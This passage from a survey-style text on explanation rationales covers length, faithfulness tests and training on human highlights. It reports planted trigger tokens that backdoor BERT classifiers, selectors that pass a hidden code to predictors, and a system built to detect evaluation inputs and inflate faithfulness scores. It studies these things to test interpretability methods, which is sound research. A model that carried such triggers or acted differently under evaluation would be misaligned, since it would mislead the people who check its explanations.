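All five earlier numbers are necessary, so highlighting them would be perfectly faithful. Someone who saw only those numbers and the answer would know every input to the calculation but would have to guess the rule.

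## Can a short rationale be a true account of what the model used?

Suppose someone adds a made-up word, "zib", to some of the film reviews in a classifier's training data and labels all of those reviews negative. The classifier learns to associate "zib" with the negative label. Now suppose the classifier receives the earlier review with "zib" added: "The film starts slowly but is truly zib funny and deeply moving." It answers "negative" but would have answered "positive" without "zib", so the true rationale is one token long.

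A very short rationale can be true. The rationale "zib" is faithful, like the stray space before a full stop in the earlier examples, though neither would match any human highlights. It is harder to say whether attribution methods find such rationales, and whether anyone can check them when nobody has planted a known answer.

### Planting the answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods on real classifiers of this kind. They planted three kinds of rule:

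- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if another planted token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" are both in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For each rule, they copied some real texts, inserted the planted tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Adding these copies made the training data 20% larger. They trained one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data, then tested both on new texts that all contained planted tokens. The models trained with planted tokens were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained without them were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Nothing else in the texts indicated the label, so the successful models must have relied on the planted tokens.

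Bastings and colleagues scored each attribution method by the share of planted tokens among its one or two highest-ranked tokens. The rationale always has as many tokens as the true answer, so its length can't lower the score. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews. The short reviews average 20 tokens, and the long ones are about ten times as long.

| Method | Short: single | Short: context | Short: pair | Long: single | Long: context | Long: pair |
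|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A gradient gives a list of numbers for each token, which researchers have to reduce to one score. Using the list's overall magnitude as the score identified nearly all the planted tokens. Using the mean, in which positive and negative numbers cancel out, identified fewer than half.

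The best method also depended on the model. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, gradient × input found 92% of the ordered-pair tokens in short reviews, compared with 31% for BERT. Gradient size did much worse on the LSTM and typically found only one of two planted tokens. In Wikipedia comments with an ordered pair, a reader would have needed to see the top 13 tokens, on average, to find both. The top two tokens were often not the true two-token rationale.

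These results show that short, faithful rationales exist and that some methods can find them. But planted tokens may be unusually easy to find, because the original texts never contain them. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the correct rationale is known only for texts with planted tokens, not for ordinary reviews.

### The smallest set that gives the same output

Greedy rationalization looks for a short rationale without any planted answer. Vafa and colleagues designed it for models that predict the next word of a text:

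1. Start with the token just before the predicted word, which these models need to make a prediction.
2. Try adding each remaining token in turn, and record the probability that the model gives to the word it originally predicted.
3. Keep the token that raises this probability most.
4. Stop if the original word is now the model's top prediction. Otherwise, return to step 2.

If S_n is the rationale after n additions and y is the predicted word, each round adds the token

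$w^* = \arg\max_{w \notin S_n} p(y \mid S_n \cup \{w\})$

Suppose the predicted word is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, adding "hungry" gives 0.13, and adding "The" or "and" gives 0.04 or less. The procedure therefore adds "loud" to the rationale. In the worst case, the rationale grows to include the full text.

The result is not always the smallest set, but checking every set is rarely feasible, since a text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ sets. Vafa and colleagues could check all the smaller sets for 40 prompts with short solutions, such as one where the model has to name "the capital" after an earlier mention of Japan. The greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest ones. Attention and gradient methods, which added tokens in order of their scores until the model made its original prediction again, gave rationales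 2.6 to 7.4 times as long as the shortest.

Each prompt also contained an irrelevant sentence, for example about a dream. Only 43% of the greedy rationales contained none of its words, though no other method exceeded 13%. Including a word from that sentence isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may have used that word.

Vafa and colleagues compared the rationales with people's choices on 107 passages from Lambada, a collection of narrative texts in which the task is to predict the last word. One person ranked 15 words by how much they would help with the prediction. Another saw these words one at a time and guessed the last word after each. The human highlights were the words revealed up to the first correct guess, and they averaged 6.0 words. The table compares them with some of the automatic rationales.

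| Method | Average tokens | IOU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Attention, all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient (size) | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Greedy rationales matched human rationales best, but largely because they were shorter. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the first five tokens, attention averaged over all layers matched human rationales better than the greedy method did. But recovering the model's prediction took many more tokens with attention, which lowered its precision.

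The model also needed about three times as many tokens as people needed words, though the true ratio is a little lower because some words are several tokens. Words that are enough for a person may not be enough for the model, even when both reach the same answer.

### How length affects the faithfulness tests

A rationale can contain enough words to produce the model's output but leave out others the model used. Suppose a simple classifier adds 2 points for "funny", adds 2 for "moving", subtracts 1 for "slowly" and ignores all other words. It converts the total s into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The film review "The film starts slowly but is truly funny and deeply moving" gets a total of 3, so its probability is 0.95. A greedy search for a rationale would stop at "funny", which is enough for a positive label, and leave out "moving" and "slowly", which also affected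 the probability.

The table gives the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of four rationales. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed from the input, so higher is better.

| Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| funny, moving | −0.03 | 0.68 |
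| funny, moving, slowly | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| the entire review | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Adding "moving" improves both scores. A longer rationale usually scores better because keeping it preserves more of the evidence and removing it takes more away, but including evidence against the label lowers the scores. The three-word rationale is the only complete list of what this classifier used, yet it scores worse than the two-word one on both measures because it includes "slowly". It scores exactly the same as highlighting the entire review.

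Averaging comprehensiveness over the five lengths that DeYoung and colleagues used (1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens) can hide the fact that a short rationale misses what the classifier used. Suppose a classifier's confidence on a 100-token text drops from 1.00 to 0.50 whenever the word "zib" is missing, and no other word matters. If an attribution method ranks "zib" eighth, its comprehensiveness at the five lengths is 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, which averages 0.30. Another method, on another text, might have values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, which also average 0.30. The average doesn't show that the one-token and five-token rationales from the first text leave out "zib".

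Studies that start at longer lengths miss such failures. In the "zib" example, the method that ranked the word eighth would look perfect at all five lengths that Tropeano and colleagues used, the shortest of which was 10% of the text.

A fair comparison of methods also needs rationales of equal length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares single tokens with pairs of phrases, which contain more tokens. For each text, it counts the tokens in the top phrase pairs and takes enough items from the other methods to match that number. It also includes a random selection of the same average length.

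Random selections are a useful reference because they show how much of a score comes from length alone. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, where lower sufficiency is better, attention averaged 0.583 on e-SNLI sentence pairs, worse than the 0.487 for random scores. On film reviews, attention did much better than random scores, with 0.097 compared with 0.330.

### Fragments the model never learned to read

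A more basic objection is that confidence may drop just because the model wasn't trained on fragments. When Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 the single token "the", placed anywhere except at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the objection needs a different basis. For one particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence. The problem is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, while its reaction to unfamiliar fragments depends partly on its random starting weights and on design choices.

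They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The input is then just the mask, whatever the word was. The training data never included a mask alone, so it didn't determine the model's answer to that input, yet every importance score depends on that answer.

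One remedy is to train the model on cut texts. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy on cut texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

The same tests often gave worse scores for models trained on cut texts. Hase and colleagues tried many random selections for each text and kept the one with the best score. On sentence pairs, the average sufficiency of these selections (lower is better) was −0.02 for ordinary models and 0.15 for models trained on cut texts. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, comprehensiveness (higher is better) fell from 0.56 to 0.32. They conclude that unfamiliar fragments make good scores easier to obtain, because some fragments happen to push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. So a short rationale's excellent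 score may partly reflect how the model reacts to unfamiliar fragments.

Training on incomplete texts can also change the length of rationales. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on incomplete texts of all lengths. Selecting each token with a coin toss would rarely have produced short texts, since 99% of selections from 1,024 tokens would contain between 464 and 560. On the prompts about capitals and similar facts, greedy rationales averaged 13.1 tokens before this training and 7.1 after. The number of tokens a model needs therefore depends partly on how well it predicts from incomplete text.

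The drawback is that retraining produces a different model, which may not rely on the same words as the original. Its rationales therefore may not explain a system already in use.

Researchers who can't retrain the model can still choose how to remove words. For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues found that using mask tokens, or blocking the model's attention to the removed words, reduced accuracy the least. Setting the words' numerical representations to zero was up to 10 points worse than using mask tokens. Bastings and colleagues got better results from LIME with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. They suggest this is because the mask token never appeared when their classifiers were trained on the task.

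Another option is to weaken words instead of removing them, as Muscato and colleagues did. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) does this by blanking out a random part of each token's numerical representation. A token with an importance score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its representation in the sufficiency test and 20% in the comprehensiveness test. This avoids having to choose k, but it evaluates the full set of scores, not the short rationale a reader would see. A partly blanked word is probably also unfamiliar to the model.

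*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines token scores as faithful only if they predict the effect of changing the input in ways the model encountered in training. By this definition, a masking test is valid only for a model trained on masked texts, so most faithfulness results for ordinary models would not qualify.

### What a sufficiency score measures

Even with familiar input, a sufficiency score is hard to interpret. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 from the rationale alone in each of three texts, but 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 from the full texts. The sufficiency scores are then 0.15, 0 and −0.20. The rationales are equally strong, so the scores differ only because of the other words, which support the label in the first text and undermine it in the third.

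In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested whether sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is. They calculated it for human highlights in six datasets, which covered arguments, film reviews, hate speech, sentence pairs and two grammatical tasks, using four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters. If a low score means an informative rationale, they reasoned, it should go with two other results:

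- A model should find it easier to learn which tokens belong to the rationale.
- A classifier should improve more when its training directs its attention to the rationale.

The results matched neither expectation. Sufficiency had no clear relationship with how well models learned to identify the highlighted tokens. For BERT, lower sufficiency scores were associated with larger improvements in classification, but the correlation of −0.49 was not statistically significant. The other three models showed little or no relationship.

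For individual texts, however, the models were often more accurate when the sufficiency score was high. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest scores to the 10% with the lowest. On the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the trained model was 62 percentage points more accurate on the high-scoring texts. For ModernBERT, a newer model, the equivalent difference was one point. The researchers conclude that the score reflects the effect of the words outside the rationale, and propose renaming it "contextual impact".

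Part of the result for individual texts follows from the formula. This study measured the model's confidence in the correct label, not in the label it chose. A score above 0.5 is possible only if the model, given the full text, assigns the correct label a probability above 0.5, which means it was right. With two labels, a score below −0.5 is possible only if the model was wrong. BERT's results on arguments had exactly these two thresholds. The case for the new name is still good because it depends on what the formula subtracts, not on the correlation.

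Length may also have affected the study's results. For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues compared the words that at least one annotator had highlighted with the shorter set that all of them had highlighted. The longer rationales had lower sufficiency scores for all four models. They take this as a sign that the disputed words are informative, which may be true. But longer rationales also leave out less of the text, which could lower the scores by itself, and the study did not compare them with the same number of random words.

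### When the selected words are a code

Select-then-predict models seem to avoid these difficulties, because the predictor sees only the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues called such models "inherently faithful" and didn't test their faithfulness, though they noted that this description assumes the selector and the predictor are independent. When the two are trained together, the selected words can become a code, the kind of signal that Jacovi and Goldberg tested for. For example, the selector might pass on a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. The predictor would then use only the comma to identify a positive review, but the comma wouldn't show why the selector judged the review positive.

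Pressure to be brief makes such a code more attractive. In the form that Vafa and colleagues give for these models, training minimises

$\lambda k - \log p(y \mid r)$

where k is the number of tokens in the rationale r, λ is the charge per token, and p(y | r) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. Suppose that eight words of real evidence and a one-token code both give a probability of 0.95, while an empty rationale gives 0.50.

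| Charge per token | Eight words of evidence | One-token code | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

With the lower penalty, the code has only a slightly lower loss than the evidence. With the higher penalty, its loss is far lower, and even selecting nothing gives a lower loss than selecting the evidence. Vafa and colleagues note that these models sometimes produce empty rationales.

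In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues measured how often real selectors pass meaningless tokens to the predictor. They trained Lei and colleagues' design on beer reviews, with BERT as both selector and predictor. They counted a review as a failure if the predicted label was correct but the rationale had little overlap with the human highlights and a large share of it was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. The table shows the percentage of reviews that failed under different thresholds.

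| Overlap with human highlights | At least 30% meaningless tokens | At least 40% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.2 | 47.7 | 30.7 | 12.4 |
| At most 0.3 | 69.8 | 44.9 | 17.5 |

The 30% threshold is generous because ordinary sentences contain many such words, so a readable passage about the wrong aspect of the beer could count as a failure. The figures of 12% and 17% are better evidence of meaningless selections, though they don't prove that the predictor was decoding a signal. The failures weren't apparent from accuracy, since the BERT version predicted 82% of the labels correctly, compared with 78% for a version with a simpler network that failed much less often.

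Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to BERT's final layers, where the numerical representations of different tokens become very similar. This makes it hard for the selector to distinguish useful words from useless ones. If it picks useless ones early in training, a powerful predictor can learn to get the labels right anyway, and training then does little to correct the selector.

The failure experiment did not test the effect of shorter rationales. Every model had a target of selecting 20% of the text and was penalized for selecting more or less, so a selector could not choose only a single comma without a penalty. The idea that shorter limits cause more failures therefore rests on the cost argument.

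Their solution splits one BERT model in two. The first seven layers select the words, before the representations become too similar, and the remaining five make the prediction. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, which discourages it from adapting to bad selections. When rationales made up 10% of the text, token F1 against human highlights for aroma rose from 0.32 to 0.64.

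This shows that the selected words became more sensible, but not that the predictor relied on their meaning. In the equations, the predictor's input is the selected tokens, but the later layers of a language model normally receive the output of the earlier ones. If that is the case here, the representation of each selected word already contains information about the rest of the review from the first seven layers. The predictor could then use evidence from words that the rationale leaves out.

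## How should rationale length be chosen and reported?

Researchers mostly set the length of a rationale in one of four ways, and each can distort a comparison.

| Rule | What it requires | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the text | One number | Too short for some datasets, too long for others |
| Human count for each text | Human highlights for every text | Gives the method part of the answer |
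| Length calculated for each text | Many extra runs of the model | Favours whatever the calculation maximises |
| Model's own choice | Nothing | Mixes differences in length with differences in word choice |

A fixed share of tokens is simple, but it suits some datasets much better than others. In the six datasets used in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, the reference highlights cover, on average, from 1% of the tokens for a grammatical task to 46% for film-review sentences.

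Copying the human count for each text avoids this mismatch, but the count can leak information about the label. In a dataset where people highlight nothing in harmless comments, a count of zero reveals that the comment is harmless. The human count also isn't available for new texts, and it may be too short for readers. Readers in Shen and colleagues' study kept improving until they saw about 40% of a film review, far more than annotators had highlighted.

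Rationales can be very long when the model sets their length. When Brandl and Eberle set no limit, a model returned 80% of tokens, while people had marked 30%. In a 20-token review, the model would return 16 tokens and people would mark six. Even if the 16 included all six human highlights, token F1 would be 0.55, compared with 0.44 for 16 random tokens, and kappa would be only 0.19. A select-then-predict model with a sparsity penalty also determines its own rationale length, although LimitedInk takes the length as an input.

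### Calculating a length for each text

Peak detection derives the length from the shape of the token scores. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) instead derive it from the model's output. They start with scores from an attribution method and a maximum length N:

1. Mask the highest-scoring token and run the model again.
2. Measure how far the new probabilities of the labels are from the original ones.
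3. Repeat with the top two tokens, the top three, and so on up to N.
4. Keep the length that gives the largest difference.

For their main results, they measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JSD, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

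The simple classifier from the previous section adds 2 points each for "funny" and "moving" and subtracts 1 for "slowly". It gives the full review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Suppose N is 4 and the attribution method ranks the words by the size of their effect.

| k | Masked words | Probability of "positive" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | funny | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 2 | funny, moving | 0.27 | 0.41 |
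| 3 | funny, moving, slowly | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 4 | funny, moving, slowly, film | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The procedure chooses k = 2. It leaves out "film", which the classifier ignored, but also "slowly", which the classifier used as evidence against the label.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the procedure on four datasets with six attribution methods, using rationales made of either scattered tokens or unbroken passages. Average rationale length fell from 20% to 15 or 16% of the text on three datasets and from 10% to 7% on the fourth, which consists of medical abstracts. The resulting rationales were as comprehensive as those of the maximum length, or more so, in 38 of 48 cases, but their sufficiency was worse in 42.

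The comprehensiveness result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure selects the rationale length at which masking changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing. Despite this overlap, comprehensiveness fell in seven of the 12 cases on short film reviews. This may be because the procedure counts changes in either direction, so it may choose a length at which masking makes the model more confident.

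In one medical abstract, the model wrongly predicted that a treatment had significantly increased a score at 12 months. The fixed-length rationale included the statement that there was no difference at 12 months, while the shorter one ended before that statement. Both rationales had perfect sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so these tests couldn't show which one better explained the mistake.

The procedure also still depends on human judgment about length, since someone has to choose N. The study didn't measure agreement with people, so it doesn't show whether these lengths make rationales more plausible.

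### Training for agreement

Another way to raise agreement is to train for it. In UNIREX, Chan and colleagues train a classifier together with an extractor, a network that scores each token. The training has three losses, and the faithfulness loss has two parts:

$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$

The α values set the weight of each part. Let ℓ(·) be the classifier's prediction error on an input, calculated as −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The task loss is ℓ(x), the error on the full text. The two parts of the faithfulness loss are

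$L_{\text{comp}} = \max(-m_c,\ \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus r)) + m_c$

$L_{\text{suff}} = \max(-m_s,\ \ell(r) - \ell(x)) + m_s$

The first part is high if the classifier still does well without the rationale r, and the second is high if it does badly with the rationale alone. The margins m_c and m_s limit how far training increases these differences. Chan and colleagues average both parts over the same five lengths as DeYoung and colleagues, so training doesn't depend on a single length.

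Human highlights affect training only through the plausibility loss, which penalises the extractor when its token scores differ from the highlights. The extractor needs few of them. Its AUPRC was still around 0.75 when only 0.5% of the SST training sentences, about 35, had highlights.

The table compares the full system on SST with Integrated Gradients, which approximates its scores in a chosen number of steps.

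| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 3 steps | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.50 | 93.8% |
| Integrated Gradients, 1,000 steps | 0.278 | 0.195 | 0.59 | 93.8% |
| UNIREX, separate networks | 0.319 | 0.167 | 0.86 | 93.8% |

UNIREX's rationales match people's far better, with no loss of accuracy. Its advantage in faithfulness is large over the three-step version, which Chan and colleagues used in their main comparisons to save computation, but fairly small over the 1,000-step version.

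Across five datasets, the best UNIREX version had a combined score 32.9% higher than the strongest competing methods. Each measure is scaled from 0 for the worst method in the comparison to 1 for the best, and the combined score is the average of the results for faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. The percentage depends on which methods are included. Most of UNIREX's advantage came from plausibility and task performance, while its faithfulness was only moderate.

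### The user ratings

Chan and colleagues also showed five people 50 SST texts with highlighted words. In each text, every method highlighted as many tokens as humans had. The participants guessed the model's label. In a separate task, they saw the label and rated how well the highlights fitted it.

| Highlights | Correct guesses | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not rated |
| Human | 81.2% | 4.00 |
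| UNIREX, separate networks | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| SGT+P (trained attribution method) | 80.8% | 3.64 |
| A2R+P (select-then-predict model) | 41.2% | 2.97 |

Raters scored UNIREX rationales almost as high as human highlights, though they agreed only slightly with one another (kappa 0.16). The guesses are harder to interpret. In the first two rows, a guess counted as correct if it matched the true label, so model mistakes can't explain why human highlights lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. Perhaps the highlighting distracted people from the rest of the sentence.

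A2R+P shows that rationales can agree well with human highlights and still mislead people about the model's output. Its predictions were often wrong, but people inferred the true label from the sensible words in its rationales and so guessed the model's output incorrectly. They were also more confident with A2R+P than with any other automatic method.

### Does a faithfulness loss solve the problem?

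A2R+P illustrates the main objection to training on human highlights: an extractor that imitates people may pick sensible words regardless of what the model does. UNIREX counters this by training for faithfulness at the same time. With separate networks on SST, including the faithfulness loss raised comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 and lowered sufficiency from 0.255 to 0.167.

However, the improvement comes from changing the classifier. Top-k selection blocks the training signal, so with separate networks the faithfulness loss adjusts only the classifier. The extractor learns to pick the words people pick, and the classifier learns to depend on them. This approach is reasonable for someone building a new model, but it can't explain a model already in use.

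Chan and colleagues also trained classifiers with the faithfulness loss using fixed token scores instead of a learned extractor. Human highlights gave a comprehensiveness of 0.232, and reversed scores, which favoured the words people had not marked, gave 0.242. Random scores gave 0.171, still more than three-step Integrated Gradients without this training. Sufficiency was worse for the random and reversed scores (0.327 and 0.357) than for human highlights (0.249), so the classifier adapted less well to those selections, but it adapted enough to raise comprehensiveness for words that people wouldn't consider good reasons.

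A second problem is visible in the loss itself. If the two parts have equal weight and neither has reached its margin, their sum is, apart from a constant,

$[\ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus r)] + [\ell(r) - \ell(x)] = \ell(r) - \ell(x \setminus r)$

The error on the full text cancels out, so the faithfulness loss rewards the classifier for doing well on the picked words alone and badly on the remaining words, without directly constraining how it uses the full text. Chan and colleagues found that equal weights typically worked best.

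Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a model's behaviour on fragments can diverge from its behaviour on full texts. They added a detector that classifies each input as a full text, a rationale or a text with its rationale removed. The system returns the original model's prediction for a full text, but assigns the label complete confidence for a rationale and zero confidence for the remaining words.

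On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention rationales from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy on full texts stayed the same and the rationales stayed essentially the same. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which was higher than any genuine method scored without the trick.

Hsia and colleagues built this system deliberately. Their experiment shows that good scores on these two tests can't rule out the same trick in UNIREX classifiers, especially when training has optimised those scores, but it doesn't show that those classifiers learn it. A joint loss therefore only partly answers the objection. A stronger check would use evidence that played no part in training, such as a planted word that determines the label. An extractor that learned only from human highlights might well miss that word.

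*Learning to Explain* takes the opposite view. It trains a network to predict human highlights from a model's attention patterns and defends agreement with those highlights as the more principled measure, because faithfulness tests use unfamiliar inputs and have no known right answer. These criticisms are fair, but they don't make agreement evidence about the model.

### What training on human highlights improves

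Some researchers train the model's own attention to match human highlights instead of using an extractor. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this changes what the model relies on. They applied attribution methods that were not used in the training and measured agreement with the highlights by AUC, the probability that a highlighted token ranks above an unhighlighted one, so 0.50 is chance level.

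| Training | AUC, trained scores | AUC, independent method | F1 for labels, SST | F1 for labels, other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | not applicable | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Attention across all layers, strict | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Training the last layer's attention raised its agreement with the human highlights from 0.36 to 0.79 but left the independent method's score unchanged. The earlier layers could still use other words, which the measure targeted in training would not detect. To raise the independent score, Ferreira and colleagues had to train attention across all layers and require a close match with the highlights, which made the classifier less accurate. Relying on the words people choose seems to reduce accuracy, at least for this model and task.

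This matters for systems that display attention as an explanation. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention on human highlights and presents the tokens with the most attention as the model's rationale. Those tokens would probably match human highlights even if the classifier relied on something else.

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a control missing from earlier studies. They trained attention on either human highlights or the same number of random tokens, chosen to avoid the highlights where possible. On sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, random tokens often improved accuracy about as much as human highlights did. SHAP rationales didn't match human highlights better when attention did. The researchers suggest that attention training mainly adds noise, which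 keeps a model from memorising a small training set.

Human highlights did help when the data contained a strong misleading clue. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in some training reviews so that positive ones had only exclamation marks and negative ones only question marks. When 75% of the training reviews had this clue, BERT's F1 on unmodified reviews was 0.55. One form of attention training raised it to 0.83 with human highlights but only 0.57 with random tokens. SHAP didn't reveal the improvement from human highlights. F1 was still 0.01 on reviews with the clue reversed, so BERT continued to follow the punctuation when it was there.

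Other results are also mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that training attention on highlights could help BERT recognise arguments on new topics, but the benefit varied between tasks and models. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) found that medical experts' highlights weren't enough on their own to teach a model to produce plausible rationales. Training on additional medical reports gave statistically similar agreement.

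Agreement can also improve without human highlights. Brinner and Zarrieß trained a single model to classify texts, score their tokens and check what information about the label remained in the unselected words. It agreed with people better than earlier methods of this kind did. This agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement from an extractor that learned by imitation, although the model's training also controlled the form of its rationales.

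Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, used human highlights for only 10% of the training texts. They first trained a natural language inference model to compare each sentence with the claim or question, then used its outputs to train a select-then-predict model to pick sentences. The table gives F1 for whole sentences.

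| Dataset | No highlights | 10% of highlights, with inference model | All highlights | Sentences picked, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 100% |
| MultiRC | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 57% |
| BoolQ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 20% |

Both agreement and accuracy improved over the version without highlights on all three datasets. The BoolQ score is low mainly because the model picked too few sentences, rather than the wrong ones. A rationale with a fifth as many sentences as people marked can have an F1 of at most about 0.33. Yeo and colleagues treated the design as inherently faithful and didn't test whether it was, so the selected sentences could still encode the answer.

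### Reporting a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two invented attribution methods on 200 film reviews. Each review has 100 tokens, of which the merged highlights of three annotators cover 20. One paper reports a token F1 of 0.47 for method A with k = 10, and another reports 0.54 for method B with k = 30. Method B looks better, but the lengths differ. A more informative report would include six steps:

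1. Describe how people made the highlights, including the instructions, the interface and the merging rule.
2. Score both methods at several lengths, next to a random selection of the same length.
3. Give one score with k equal to the human count for each text.
4. Score the full rankings, if both methods produce one.
5. Measure how well another annotator agrees with the same merged highlights.
6. Test faithfulness separately, using equal lengths and a random baseline.

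The second and third steps might give these results:

| k | Precision, A | Token F1, A | Precision, B | Token F1, B | Token F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 (human count) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Method A is clearly better up to the human count, and the two methods perform about equally at k = 30. Method B's F1 triples between k = 5 and k = 30, but it stays at 2.25 times the random score because its precision doesn't change.

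The remaining steps add four measures:

| Measure | A | B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, k = 20 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.50 for a fourth annotator |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.23 for a random ranking |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 20 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 for random tokens |
| Sufficiency, k = 20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.35 for random tokens |

Method A agrees with the merged highlights nearly as well as another person does, but method B does better on both faithfulness measures. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each faithfulness score by its random baseline, which makes scores easier to compare between models. Here, comprehensiveness would be 2.5 times the random level for A and 3.5 times for B. Ideally, the researcher would run this test on a model whose training included incomplete texts.

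If one method were a self-explanation, the researcher could prompt for 5, 10, 20 and 30 words and report how many the model returned. The researcher would have to leave out average precision unless the model also ranked the words. If either method had learned from human highlights, the researcher should report that too, since its agreement with human highlights would then be weaker evidence about the model.

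Given these results, someone who wants to show readers the relevant parts of a review would probably choose method A, while someone looking for a fault in the classifier should start with method B.
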